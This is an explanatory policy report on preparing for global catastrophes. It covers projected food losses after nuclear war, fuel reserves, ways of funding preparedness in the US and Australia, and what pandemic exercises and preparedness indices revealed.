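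The losses would be very uneven. An earlier study of the American Midwest found that the smaller war would lower maize yields by about 10 per cent on average for a decade, and by 20 per cent in the worst year. After the larger war, summer temperatures would drop below freezing across much of the northern grain belt, and almost nothing would grow there. Australia would do far better. It grows mostly wheat, and much of its farmland is warmer than is ideal for wheat, so some cooling might help. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could still feed its people after the larger war.

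The table compares these projections with each country's needs. It assumes that people eat the grain directly, waste nothing and each need 2,100 kilocalories a day.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Main grain crop in a normal year | 400 million tonnes of maize | 30 million tonnes of wheat |
| People it could feed | 1.9 billion | 133 million |
| Loss the country could absorb | 82 per cent | 79 per cent |
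| Projection for the smaller war | Down about 10 per cent | Small change, possibly a gain |
| Projection for the larger war | Nearly total loss in the north | Much smaller loss than in most countries |

Americans would therefore not have to starve after the smaller war, although prices would rise and poor importing countries would suffer badly. If the larger war destroyed 95 per cent of the maize crop, the rest would feed about 95 million people, just over a quarter of the US population.

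Scientists disagree most about the soot. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, with little effect on the climate. The Rutgers group replied that the simulated fires had too little fuel. How much soot would stay in the air depends on how much of a modern city burns and how intensely, which nobody can test. The crop models, on the other hand, may underestimate food losses, because they assume that farmers can still get fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

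### What could replace the lost food

The quickest source of extra food is the grain that people now feed to animals or turn into fuel. Roughly two-fifths of American maize goes to livestock and a third or more to ethanol. Chickens return only about an eighth of the calories they eat, and cattle far less. A government facing a long famine would therefore want farmers to slaughter most grain-fed animals early and leave the rest to graze. Farmers would resist unless the government compensated them, and mills built for animal feed would need to switch to making human food.

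The United States also usually has about 45 million tonnes of maize in storage before the new harvest. Eaten directly, that would feed the whole population for about 230 days:

45 million tonnes × 3.65 million kilocalories per tonne ÷ (340 million × 2,100) = 230 days

Switching crops takes at least a season. Farmers could replace maize with potatoes, barley or varieties that mature quickly in the cold, if they could get the seed. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University estimated in 2025 that switching to suitable maize varieties would raise production after a nuclear war by about 10 per cent compared with making no change, though the harvest would still be tiny. They suggested storing seed kits suited to each region in advance, which would cost little.

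New food sources could contribute more in the worst cases. Paper mills and breweries could make sugar from wood and other plant fibre, and *No Place to Hide* counts a large industrial base as an advantage partly for this reason. A 2024 study, also led by Florian Ulrich Jehn, found that seaweed farms in tropical waters could grow the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could eat only a small part of it, and the rest would have to go to animal feed or fuel.

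The American maize store would run out in less than eight months, before the seaweed farms were ready. Diverting animal feed could fill the gap, but only if officials began rationing while the shops were still full. Nobody has tried to expand production of any of these new foods at close to the necessary speed. A government could pay one paper mill to make food-grade sugar for a few weeks to find out what goes wrong.

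Trade would need to continue because food would be far from many of the people who need it. Countries tend to restrict exports during shortages, and when India, Vietnam and others did so in 2007 and 2008, the price of rice roughly tripled even though the world had enough. After a real harvest failure, the pressure to hoard would be much stronger. In a normal year, Australia's wheat surplus could feed about 105 million people abroad, which is less than a third of the American population and a tiny fraction of the people who would be hungry in Asia.

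### Is Australia the safest place?

*No Place to Hide*, published in the journal *Global Challenges* in August 2026, calls Australia "plausibly the most resilient place on Earth" against global catastrophes. Jehn and colleagues considered three groups of hazard: a sudden loss of sunlight, the collapse of infrastructure and biological disasters. They found 75 relevant documents in a database search that began with 3,200, and specialists suggested another 77. From these they listed the features that make a society resilient, then recorded which countries the documents named and which others had those features.

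The New Daily's *The safest place on Earth in a global catastrophe* (2026) describes a study of documents in which the features most consistently linked to resilience were isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good governance and decentralised systems. The study's evidence on isolation includes excess deaths during COVID-19, which were 65 per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. Australia was the only country directly named in the documents as resilient to all three groups of hazard.

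The United States fares worse. Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* lists the country's exposure to nuclear attack and solar storms, and its poor record on COVID-19, which the study attributes partly to weak social cohesion.

The method can't support an exact ranking. Mention counts partly reflect which countries researchers like to write about, and one mention was enough to put a feature on the list. Jehn and colleagues acknowledged that a single ranking was impossible, because nobody can say objectively whether low inequality matters more than a domestic supply of fertiliser. News reports also differ on the runners-up. The New Daily lists New Zealand, Switzerland, Japan and Argentina as particularly resilient, while Live Science puts Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand next and warns that Japan relies too heavily on trade.

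A 2023 comparison of 38 island countries on 13 factors also put Australia first, followed by New Zealand (Taipei Times, 2023). But Matt Boyd worked on both that study and *No Place to Hide*, so they aren't fully independent. Other studies give different answers depending on what they measure. A ranking from Anglia Ruskin University favoured New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Tasmania, according to The Week's *The best places to survive the collapse of society*. *Identifying geographic hotspots* leaves out politics and finds some of the largest resilient areas in the United States, Russia and China.

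David Denkenberger, who directs a research group on feeding people in disasters, told Live Science that a useful next step would be to estimate how likely and severe each catastrophe is. Such estimates would help Australian ministers more than another ranking. Ministers can reduce the country's dependence on imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser, which the study identifies as its weak points.

### How long the fuel would last

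Australia has two oil refineries left and imports most of its refined fuel, much of it from South Korea and Singapore, which import the crude oil they refine. Australia also stopped making cars in 2017 and buys most of its tractors and harvesters abroad, so spare parts would run short after diesel did. New Zealand is in a similar position. According to Newswav's *End of the World*, Nick Wilson, who co-wrote the 2023 comparison, pointed out that New Zealand no longer refines any fuel and needs imported diesel, pesticides and machinery to farm.

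A fuel reserve's size is usually given in days of normal use. The time it would last in an emergency is:

days of normal use in reserve ÷ (share of normal use allowed − share of normal supply still arriving)

Suppose Australia has a 30-day reserve of diesel, roughly what its fuel companies held in the early 2020s.

| Use allowed | No new supply | A tenth of normal supply arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 30 days | 33 days |
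| 50 per cent | 60 days | 75 days |
| 25 per cent | 120 days | 200 days |
| 10 per cent | 300 days | Indefinitely |

Farms use less than a tenth of Australia's diesel. If a stock equal to 30 days of national use were reserved for farms, it could last a whole wheat season, from sowing in autumn to harvest in early summer. But trucks and trains would then have no diesel to move the grain to cities, and hospitals would have none for their generators. Rationing the whole country to 25 per cent of normal use would leave some diesel for transport, but with no new supply the stock would last only four months. If rationing began in May, the diesel would run out in September, before wheat planted in May was ready to harvest.

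When rationing is strict, even a small amount of new fuel makes the reserve last much longer. At a 25 per cent ration, a tenth of normal supply adds 80 days, compared with only three days if people use fuel as usual. Acting early also makes a large difference. If a government waited two weeks before restricting sales, almost half of the reserve would be gone, and a 25 per cent ration would then last 64 days instead of 120. Officials should decide beforehand who gets fuel first and what event would start rationing, since both decisions cost almost nothing.

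Doubling the reserve would cost more. Australia uses about 33 billion litres of diesel a year, so another 30 days' supply is about 2.7 billion litres. At an assumed price of A$1 a litre before tax, the fuel would cost A$2.7 billion, or almost A$100 per resident, plus the cost of the tanks. The government could sell the fuel later, so the main continuing cost is interest. At 5 per cent, this would be about A$135 million a year, which would be justified if the extra fuel averted 23 expected deaths a year. Good Ancestors estimates 42 expected deaths a year from famine after a large eruption, and extra diesel is unlikely to prevent more than half of them. The case for a larger reserve therefore depends on war and ordinary disruptions to shipping, which are more common.

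### Stockpiles, local production or agreements

Stockpiles are available from the first day of a crisis and don't depend on other countries, which is why Switzerland makes importers hold several months' supply of grain, fuel and medicines. They suit goods that keep well and that people need immediately. But stockpiles eventually run out, and diesel and many medicines degrade in storage, so someone has to keep replacing them. Governments also sell reserves when the danger seems remote. The United States sold the last of the wheat in its emergency food reserve in 2008 and held the proceeds as cash. Cash is useful when one country has a famine and others have grain to sell, but it would buy little in a worldwide shortage.

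A reserve can be almost useless if it is stored too far away. In 2020 Australia bought about A$94 million of crude oil and stored it in the United States, weeks away by sea. The oil equalled less than two days of Australian consumption, and the government sold it in 2022.

Local production lasts longer than a stockpile and can adapt to unforeseen needs. In December 2021 Australia nearly ran out of AdBlue, a urea-based fluid that modern diesel trucks need, after China restricted urea exports. The government paid the chemical company Incitec Pivot to increase output at its Brisbane plant, and the trucks kept running. About a year later the company closed the plant because it couldn't get affordable gas. Keeping the uncompetitive plant open would have required a yearly subsidy, and a local factory may still need imported parts or ingredients.

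American plans also expect too much of factories, according to *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Brown, 2025), testimony to a Senate committee by the head of Global Shield. Agencies often plan to order more of whatever runs short and hope that companies can make it. Brown wants agencies to find out in advance what companies can produce. He would also revive a Cold War reserve of executives who trained to join the government in an emergency. The reserve would cost little, but the executives' own companies might need them most then.

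Agreements with neighbours cost less than either alternative, and they let each country specialise. New Zealand and Singapore negotiated one in 2025 under which neither would restrict exports of essential supplies to the other. But a promise is hard to enforce when the partner's own citizens are in danger. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses to Australia because Italy was short of doses. An agreement also fails if the partner has nothing to send. Singapore, for example, would have no fuel to send Australia if tankers stopped bringing it crude oil.

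Jehn told Live Science that countries have little chance of reaching a fair agreement on food after a catastrophe has begun. Australia could agree beforehand to trade grain for its neighbours' diesel, since they would need grain as badly as it would need fuel. This agreement would be easier to keep than a one-sided promise, because either side could stop deliveries if the other cheated. It should specify quantities, ports and who provides the ships. Australia would still need enough fuel of its own to bring in the first harvest, or it would have no grain to trade.

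## Raising the money and keeping it

Fuel reserves, vaccine factories and trained staff cost money every year, including years without a catastrophe. Legislators can postpone that spending without anyone noticing. Advocates therefore need to keep the funding in later budgets, which is often harder than securing it the first time.

### Six ways to pay

| Mechanism | Who pays | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
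| Yearly appropriation | Taxpayers | Legislators don't renew it |
| Multi-year fund | Taxpayers, through money set aside early | Legislators take it back, or ministers redirect it |
| Fixed share of disaster spending | Taxpayers | Officials stop making the transfer |
| Advance purchase commitment | Taxpayers or donors, mostly on delivery | The buyer cancels, usually at a cost once it has signed |
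| Levy or compulsory insurance | Firms that create the risk, and their customers | Industry persuades legislators to repeal it |
| Philanthropic seed money | Donors | The donor changes priorities |

Yearly appropriations are the easiest funding to cut because they end unless legislators renew them. FEMA's Pre-Disaster Mitigation grants, which pay for local projects that members of Congress choose, received $190.6 million in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026). Funding returned the next year, at $189.7 million, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Pre-Disaster Mitigation Grant Program* (2026). A town can still build a levee after a one-year gap in funding, but a vaccine team would probably break up if it went unpaid that long.

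A multi-year fund keeps its money unless legislators act to take it back. The 2021 infrastructure law gave $200 million a year for five years to Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), FEMA's main competitive grant programme for reducing damage before disasters.

Under a 2018 law, the president may also set aside money for BRIC after each major disaster, equal to 6 per cent of the main federal relief grants. If those grants came to $15 billion in a year, BRIC could get $900 million without a new vote. The money grows after bad years, when voters are most worried about disasters. But relief spending is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a bad hurricane season doesn't make nuclear war more likely.

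In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, usually only if it works. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumonia vaccines suited to poor countries. Economists who studied the scheme, including one of its designers, estimate that the vaccines saved about 700,000 lives, though companies might have supplied some of the doses anyway. Treasuries like paying only for success, but companies have to believe the buyer will still want the product years later.

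Governments can raise money through levies on the firms that create a risk. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, under a law that Congress renews every five years. A similar fee could support DNA screening. If American sales of synthetic DNA were $500 million a year (an illustrative figure), a 1 per cent fee would cover the $5 million a year that H.R. 3029 would authorise for NIST's work. However, a regulator that depends on an industry's fees may hesitate to restrict that industry.

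Compulsory insurance can also reward careful firms with lower premiums. Each American nuclear power site must carry $500 million of liability cover, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared pool. Together these would provide about $16 billion, enough to compensate about 1,100 deaths at $14.2 million each. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, but an insurer with $500 million at stake has a good reason to inspect the laboratory or AI developer it covers.

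Philanthropists can pay for work before governments are ready to. The Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and three governments launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017 with $460 million, and the coalition was funding Oxford University's work on a related coronavirus before COVID-19 appeared. But donors can leave quickly. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Seed money is therefore best spent on trials and prototypes that a government could take over.

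### The pandemic plan that Congress did not fund

In September 2021 the Biden White House published a plan to prepare for future pandemics at a cost of $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Vaccines would have received about $24 billion, the largest share. Congress never funded the plan as a whole.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years | Not funded as a package |
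| November 2021 | About $3 billion for pandemic preparedness in the House's Build Back Better bill | The Senate never passed the bill |
| March 2022 | $81.7 billion over five years in the president's budget | Congress provided none of it |
| December 2022 | Spending law for fiscal 2023 | About $400 million more than the year before for four preparedness programmes |

The plan would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, so the $400 million increase was roughly a twentieth of what the White House wanted. In 2021 the request competed with childcare, housing and climate programmes in the same bill. By 2022 many legislators wanted to move on from the pandemic, and Republicans argued that the administration should first use its unspent COVID-19 money.

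Kaushik, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, compared the plan's $65 billion cost with the more than $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. On those figures, the plan would have paid for itself if it had even a 1-in-250 chance of preventing another pandemic as costly. But the White House might still have done better to ask first for the few billion dollars of work with the clearest benefit.

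### How the US government buys vaccines and drugs

Companies have little reason to develop a smallpox drug or an anthrax vaccine, because they may never have a customer other than the government. Three federal programmes make up most of that market:

- The **Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA)** helps companies take promising vaccines, drugs and tests through late trials.
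- **Project BioShield** buys products against specific threats, sometimes before regulators have approved them.
- The **Strategic National Stockpile** stores the products and sends them to states in an emergency.

Together they received about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2023.

BioShield began in 2004 with $5.6 billion for ten years, so that companies would know the money was there before they invested. But Congress moved more than $1 billion of it to other uses, mainly research and pandemic influenza, and from 2014 funded the programme one year at a time. The transfers went to related work, but they weakened the assurance that the ten-year fund was meant to give companies.

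BioShield's first large contract, worth $877 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from a small company called VaxGen. The government cancelled it in 2006 when VaxGen could not start a trial on time. Because payment depended on delivery, taxpayers lost little money, but they got no vaccine. When a government badly needs a product, it should sign contracts with several companies, and pay for some of the development as BARDA now does.

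Products in the stockpile also expire. It once held about 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. Most had expired by the time mpox reached the United States in May 2022, and the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses on its shelves. The government owned far more vaccine in bulk, but the manufacturer still had to put it into vials. If a vaccine lasts five years, the government has to budget for replacing a fifth of the stock every year.

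### Disaster mitigation grants since 2025

Mitigation grants pay for flood drains, safe rooms and similar projects that reduce damage from future disasters. They do almost nothing about pandemics or nuclear war, but they are a good test of how secure funding for prevention is.

BRIC was slow even before the Trump administration tried to end it. It offered about $4.8 billion from fiscal 2020 to 2023, and applicants asked for more than three times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). By late March 2026, FEMA had committed only $1 billion of the $4.6 billion for projects it had selected. The median time to review an application and award the money was seven to nine months, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post about a GAO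 audit. Towns had finished and closed out 37 projects by March 2025.

In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, and officials later told Congress that they had made its set-aside money available for other disaster costs. Twenty states sued in July. The government then told the court that it had not ended the programme or repurposed its funds. A judge ruled in December that the government had ended BRIC unlawfully, but the states had to go back to court before FEMA invited new applications for $1 billion in grants in late March 2026. The ruling doesn't oblige FEMA to award any particular grant. FEMA has also stopped using BRIC to pay for mitigation planning, according to PBS News, although planning is one of the cheapest ways to prepare for an unfamiliar disaster.

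The freeze went well beyond BRIC. By April 2026, President Trump had gone more than a year without approving a request for the mitigation money that usually accompanies disaster aid, Fortune (2026) reported. FEMA's mitigation spending averaged about $2 billion a year from 2015 to 2024, according to Rumbach's *Hazard Mitigation is Back, Baby!*. Approvals fell from about $200 million a month in January 2025 to almost nothing by the middle of the year, then recovered sharply in the spring of 2026. FEMA reopened $1.1 billion of flood grants on 30 April (FEMA, 2026). But in November the agency was still behind on approving projects in California, according to CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*.

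GAO's *DHS Grants* found that Homeland Security terminated 362 grants in 2025 and withdrew about $1 billion, nearly all of it from FEMA programmes. The department had to reverse many of these decisions, and some mitigation projects were delayed by almost a year. GAO concluded that the department did not achieve all the savings it wanted.

The law protected BRIC from abolition but not from delay. A drainage project can resume after a year, though at a higher price, but a court order alone would not be enough to reopen a vaccine factory that had lost its staff. Contracts for work that is hard to restart should therefore include penalties for late payment.

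The FEMA Act would distribute pre-disaster money by formula instead of competition and let states get projects approved in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). These changes would leave FEMA with fewer decisions to postpone. They would not help much with global catastrophes, because FEMA defines mitigation as reducing the risk from "natural hazards". In August 2021 the Biden administration made $3.46 billion in mitigation grants available under the COVID-19 disaster declarations, but directed the money to climate and weather hazards instead of preparation for the next pandemic.

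### Australia's Disaster Ready Fund

In 2014 Australia's Productivity Commission found that federal spending on mitigation was 3 per cent of what the government spent after disasters. The Disaster Ready Fund, which is meant to correct this, provides up to A$200 million a year for five years from July 2023, drawn from an investment fund of about A$4 billion. That capital originally belonged to a fund for university buildings, which an earlier government closed, so governments can redirect money even from a dedicated fund.

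Under NEMA's *Disaster Ready Fund Round Four 2026-27 Guidelines* (2026), applicants send proposals to their state or territory, whose ministers endorse the strongest. An expert panel then assesses the endorsed proposals, and the federal Minister for Emergency Management decides which to fund. Applicants generally have to match the federal money. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the government funded 362 of 811 proposals in the first two rounds, fewer than half. A third round gave A$200 million to 96 more in November 2025, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Communities receive $200 million to get disaster ready* (2025).

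The government kept A$57.5 million, or 29 per cent, of the fourth round's A$200 million to offset the cost of national preparedness programmes, which left A$142.5 million for grants. Those programmes may be worthwhile, but if the government would have funded them anyway, it has in effect cut new prevention spending without needing a vote in parliament.

A submission to the Department of Home Affairs claimed that none of the fund's money had gone to natural catastrophic disasters and that almost half had gone to bushfires. The project list in NEMA's *Disaster Ready Fund* can be used to check both claims. The table sorts 61 of the 185 first-round projects by main hazard. They are all the projects in New South Wales and the two territories, plus 20 in Queensland.

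| Main hazard | Projects | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal erosion and storm surge | 4 | A$14.5 million |
| Floods and drainage | 20 | A$12.8 million |
| Bushfires | 3 | A$2.5 million |
| Cyclones and wind | 2 | A$1.5 million |
| Earthquakes and heat | 2 | A$0.3 million |
| Several hazards, or none specified | 30 | A$29.8 million |

The first part of the claim is nearly correct. None of these projects concerns a pandemic, a supereruption or a worldwide food shortage. The closest are a plan for mass care in Canberra during "catastrophic disasters" (A$291,000) and a project to distribute food to remote communities in the Northern Territory (A$1.15 million).

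The second part is probably wrong. Bushfire projects received only 4 per cent of the money in this sample, so they could have received almost half of the full A$200 million only if about two-thirds of the remaining money went to them. Victoria has more fire projects, including a A$3 million one mentioned in the Armidale Express, but it also received almost A$5 million for pollen forecasting. The submission's bushfire figure may include projects that cover several hazards, which did receive nearly half of the money in the sample.

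Advocates want the government to stop limiting the fund to natural hazards and to start with the largest national risks rather than local proposals. They argue that the current rules disadvantage measures that help moderately against many hazards, such as a more secure food supply. The law restricts the fund to natural disasters, so parliament would probably have to amend the law before the fund could cover engineered pandemics or war. The fourth round included a route for national projects, which meets part of the demand.

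The matching rule is another obstacle, because a small state has little reason to pay half the cost of a plan that mainly benefits other states. The government could waive the rule for national projects and reserve A$20 million a year for catastrophic hazards. This spending would be worth its cost if it prevented 3.4 expected deaths a year, about 1.5 per cent of the deaths that Good Ancestors expects from pandemics and from famine after an eruption.

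The current commitment ends in June 2028. The Insurance Council of Australia wants the government to make it rolling, according to Insurance News' *Resilience fund backs almost 100 projects*. NEMA is taking comments on the design of the fifth and final round until 18 December 2026.

### What studies of returns have found

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) told FEMA that mitigation saves $6 for every dollar spent. The figure comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, which studied 23 years of federal mitigation grants. It estimated that $27 billion of spending would eventually save $160 billion. Flood projects returned about $7 per dollar, wind projects $5, and earthquake and wildfire projects $3 each.

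These are engineers' estimates of the damage the projects will prevent, so they depend on models of future disasters. FEMA also mostly funds projects whose expected savings exceed their cost, as GAO explains, so a larger programme would have to accept some weaker projects and would probably return less on average. Even so, at $6 per dollar, skipping a year of the usual $2 billion in American mitigation spending would lose about $10 billion in net savings, though much of that might only be delayed.

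Estimates for vaccine capacity are higher still. In 2021 Juan Camilo Castillo and other economists calculated in *Science* that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. Governments paid about $6 to $40 for most courses, so companies had little reason to build that much capacity based on prices alone.

Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan later studied the value of building vaccine capacity before a pandemic. They estimated that spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months of a new outbreak, would bring a net benefit of more than $500 billion. The estimate assumes that the factories would work when needed, which they might not. In 2012 the US government gave Emergent BioSolutions a $163 million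 contract to keep a Baltimore plant ready for a pandemic, and in 2021 workers there contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of COVID-19 vaccine. A factory that regularly makes ordinary vaccines is more likely to be ready than one that waits for an emergency.

### Why flood returns may not carry over

A $10 million levee that would prevent $100 million of damage in a once-in-50-years flood would save an average of $2 million a year. Over 50 years, discounted at 3 per cent, those savings are worth about $51 million, or $5 for every dollar spent. Supereruptions come about once in 15,000 years, so a $10 million measure against one would have to prevent $30 billion of damage, 300 times as much, to do equally well. It might, since a supereruption could ruin harvests worldwide, but the levee's return is not evidence of whether it would.

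The probabilities are also much less certain. Engineers have decades of river records, but estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war range from about 0.05 to 1 per cent. A measure that returns $6 per dollar at the higher estimate returns only 30 cents at the lower one.

Engineers can learn which levee designs fail because floods test them repeatedly. No country has used a seaweed farm or a crisis network in a real global catastrophe, and a programme that doesn't work provides no benefit, however likely the disaster is.

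Flood studies could also underestimate the return on catastrophe measures. They assume that the rest of the country can send builders, food and money, but after a global catastrophe replacements might not be available at any price. Most of the benefit of catastrophe measures would come from saving lives, whereas flood projects mainly protect property. Officials should estimate the return on a mask stockpile or a vaccine plant separately, and not present $6 per dollar as a general rule for prevention.

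### What voters reward

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

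Disaster relief can win a lot of votes. After the Elbe flooded in August 2002, Germany's government quickly paid for recovery and won an election the next month. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the relief raised the Social Democrats' vote in the flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and that about a quarter of that gain remained in 2005.

Both studies concern disasters that voters had experienced, and the effect could be even stronger for hazards that nobody has seen. But if voters ignore preparedness mainly because they can't see it, governments can partly fix this by choosing measures with everyday uses. Families would notice fewer winter infections in an aged-care home with cleaner air, and patients would notice a hospital generator that worked during an ordinary blackout. A later government would find these measures harder to cut than a sealed warehouse of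 respirators, which needs a law or a long contract to protect it.

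## Testing whether the measures work

A stockpile of respirators is hard to defend in a budget partly because nobody can prove that it works. A government learns very little from counting the years without a catastrophe. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of striking each year, and a new measure halves that chance. The probability of 30 quiet years in a row rises from 55 to 74 per cent, so a minister who saw 30 quiet years could easily credit a measure that had done nothing. A rough statistical rule is that after n quiet years, we can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below 3/n. A government would therefore need about 300 quiet years to show that a risk was below 1 per cent a year, and the rule assumes that the risk never changes.

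Researchers can run ordinary trials of some components, such as masks, but not of a whole national response. Governments have to rely on exercises, comparisons between countries, audits and expert forecasts to judge whether the whole response would work.

### Exercise Cumpston

In October 2006 Australia's health department spent four days rehearsing for an influenza pandemic. The rehearsal, Exercise Cumpston, cost A$4.1 million and involved more than 1,000 people, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Australia's Preparedness for a Human Influenza Pandemic* (2007). The department hired 200 actors to play air passengers, relatives, worried residents and journalists. Organisers simulated the arrival of a flight with sick passengers at Brisbane, where staff tested thermal scanners. A hospital, a general practice and a laboratory practised handling the cases. The scenario then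 jumped ahead three months, by which time the virus had reached every state and stocks of antiviral drugs and protective equipment had run down.

For its evaluation, the department set six objectives, each with performance indicators, and brought in independent observers, including ten from the defence science agency. However, those ten could not see the secure network on which officials were sharing information.

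The official report, *National Pandemic Influenza Exercise*, concluded that Australia's plans were sound and its health system was well placed to respond. It also made 12 recommendations, including that governments make joint decisions faster, clarify their quarantine laws, and write plans that they could scale to the severity of the disease. In the last recommendation, the report acknowledged that the four-day exercise had not tested whether governments could sustain a response for months. The department assigned a lead agency to each action but set no completion dates.

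The 2009 influenza pandemic exposed one of these weaknesses. The national plan still assumed a severe disease, so officials had to create a milder response phase during the outbreak. The department did not build that flexibility into the plan until 2014, eight years after the exercise showed it was needed.

In 2017 the Australian National Audit Office checked what the department had done about 68 recommendations from five later reviews. It found at least some progress on 35, but on only six of the 18 from Exercise Panda, a 2014 pandemic discussion exercise. The department had no system for recording which lessons it accepted or whether anyone had acted on them. Of the 108 staff it could call on to run the national incident room, 59 per cent had not completed the compulsory training. But the auditors judged that the department had effectively coordinated its responses to Ebola, Zika and a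 meningococcal outbreak, so neglecting lessons does not always lead to a bad response.

### What Australia had not rehearsed

In March 2020 Australia closed its borders to most foreigners and began confining returning travellers to hotels. The Australian National Audit Office later found that the country had no plan for doing either on that scale, because health experts had concluded that such measures were ineffective. The department ran many exercises after Cumpston, but none tested border measures, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why Australia was not better prepared for the Covid pandemic*. At the height of the pandemic, governments were managing 22 separate quarantine arrangements, none of which they had planned in advance, according to Deakin University research described in Medical Xpress' *Research reveals the gaps in Australia's pre-COVID quarantine planning* (2024).

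An exercise reveals little about measures its organisers have already rejected, because they choose the scenario. Exercise Cumpston could show that a thermal scanner was slow to set up, but not that Australia would need thousands of hotel rooms for quarantine.

A 2018 government stress test was more accurate, finding that departments could manage an ordinary crisis but that a "near-existential" one would overwhelm their arrangements. The responsible minister did not learn of this until after the pandemic had started, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*. The Canberra Times reported that Mike Pezzullo, who headed the Department of Home Affairs, admitted it was a mistake not to show the minister the written submission.

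Keeping the result secret also misled outsiders. Sweet (2020) wrote in *Precautionary principles* in early February that years of planning had left Australian governments ready to act on the new coronavirus. That conclusion was reasonable given the public plans and reviews, but these omitted the most worrying finding.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. It also lasted four days and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it home. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

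HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes problems that soon became familiar. The table compares four of them with later events.

| Weakness found in 2019 | What happened in 2020 | Correction since |
|---|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but could not assign work to other departments or pay for it | FEMA took over coordination in March | Congress created the White House pandemic office in 2022, but it was empty by mid-2025 |
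| HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately | Congress provided $8.3 billion 46 days after the first confirmed American case | Congress had created no reserve of that size as of 2025 |
| American factories could not make enough masks, syringes and drugs | Hospitals ran short, and states bid against one another | A 2021 law tells several departments to buy American-made protective equipment |
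| Officials did not know whether the main disaster relief law covered a pandemic | President Trump used that law to declare an emergency, then a disaster in every state | The precedent largely settles the question |

The exercise was a good guide to what would go wrong, but it came too late to prevent much of it. HHS finished its report in January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about the lessons. Officials could not have built a mask industry in five months, but they could have agreed on who would lead. Earlier administrations share the blame for the mask shortage because they never fully replaced the roughly 85 million N95 respirators distributed from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic.

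Because the exercise began 47 days into the outbreak, it also could not show whether laboratories would have a working test in the first weeks. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out faulty test kits, and the virus spread while most laboratories waited for replacements.

Reports on exercises may also leave out embarrassing failures. The National Academies note that the United States has no standard method for reviewing exercises and emergencies, and that fear of legal liability discourages useful reviews. An agency that organises an exercise, takes part in it and writes the report has obvious reasons to understate failures. HHS was fairly blunt, perhaps because many of its findings supported giving HHS more money and authority.

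### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 was a rare chance to compare predictions with results. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second, Australia fourth and New Zealand 35th.

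The World Health Organization later estimated excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. The United States had about 140 per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021. Australia and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected.

The United States ranked first on the index because it had advanced laboratories, written plans, legal powers and a large research industry. The overall score was an average, so these strengths outweighed serious weaknesses. The country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and received the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. The index also could not predict whether leaders would use the capacity they had.

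Tess Aitken and colleagues found in 2020 that countries with higher scores had reported more COVID-19 deaths. Reported deaths are a poor measure, because a country with good laboratories identifies more of its victims, so this finding does not show that preparation was harmful. India, for example, reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths there.

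Age distorts the comparison too, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Suppose it kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If everyone catches it, a country where 20 per cent of people are over 65 loses about 1.1 per cent of its population:

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 1.08%

A country where only 3 per cent are over 65 loses about 0.25 per cent. The older country has more than four times the death rate even if both governments perform equally well. Rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher preparedness scores, so a simple comparison makes preparation look less effective than it is.

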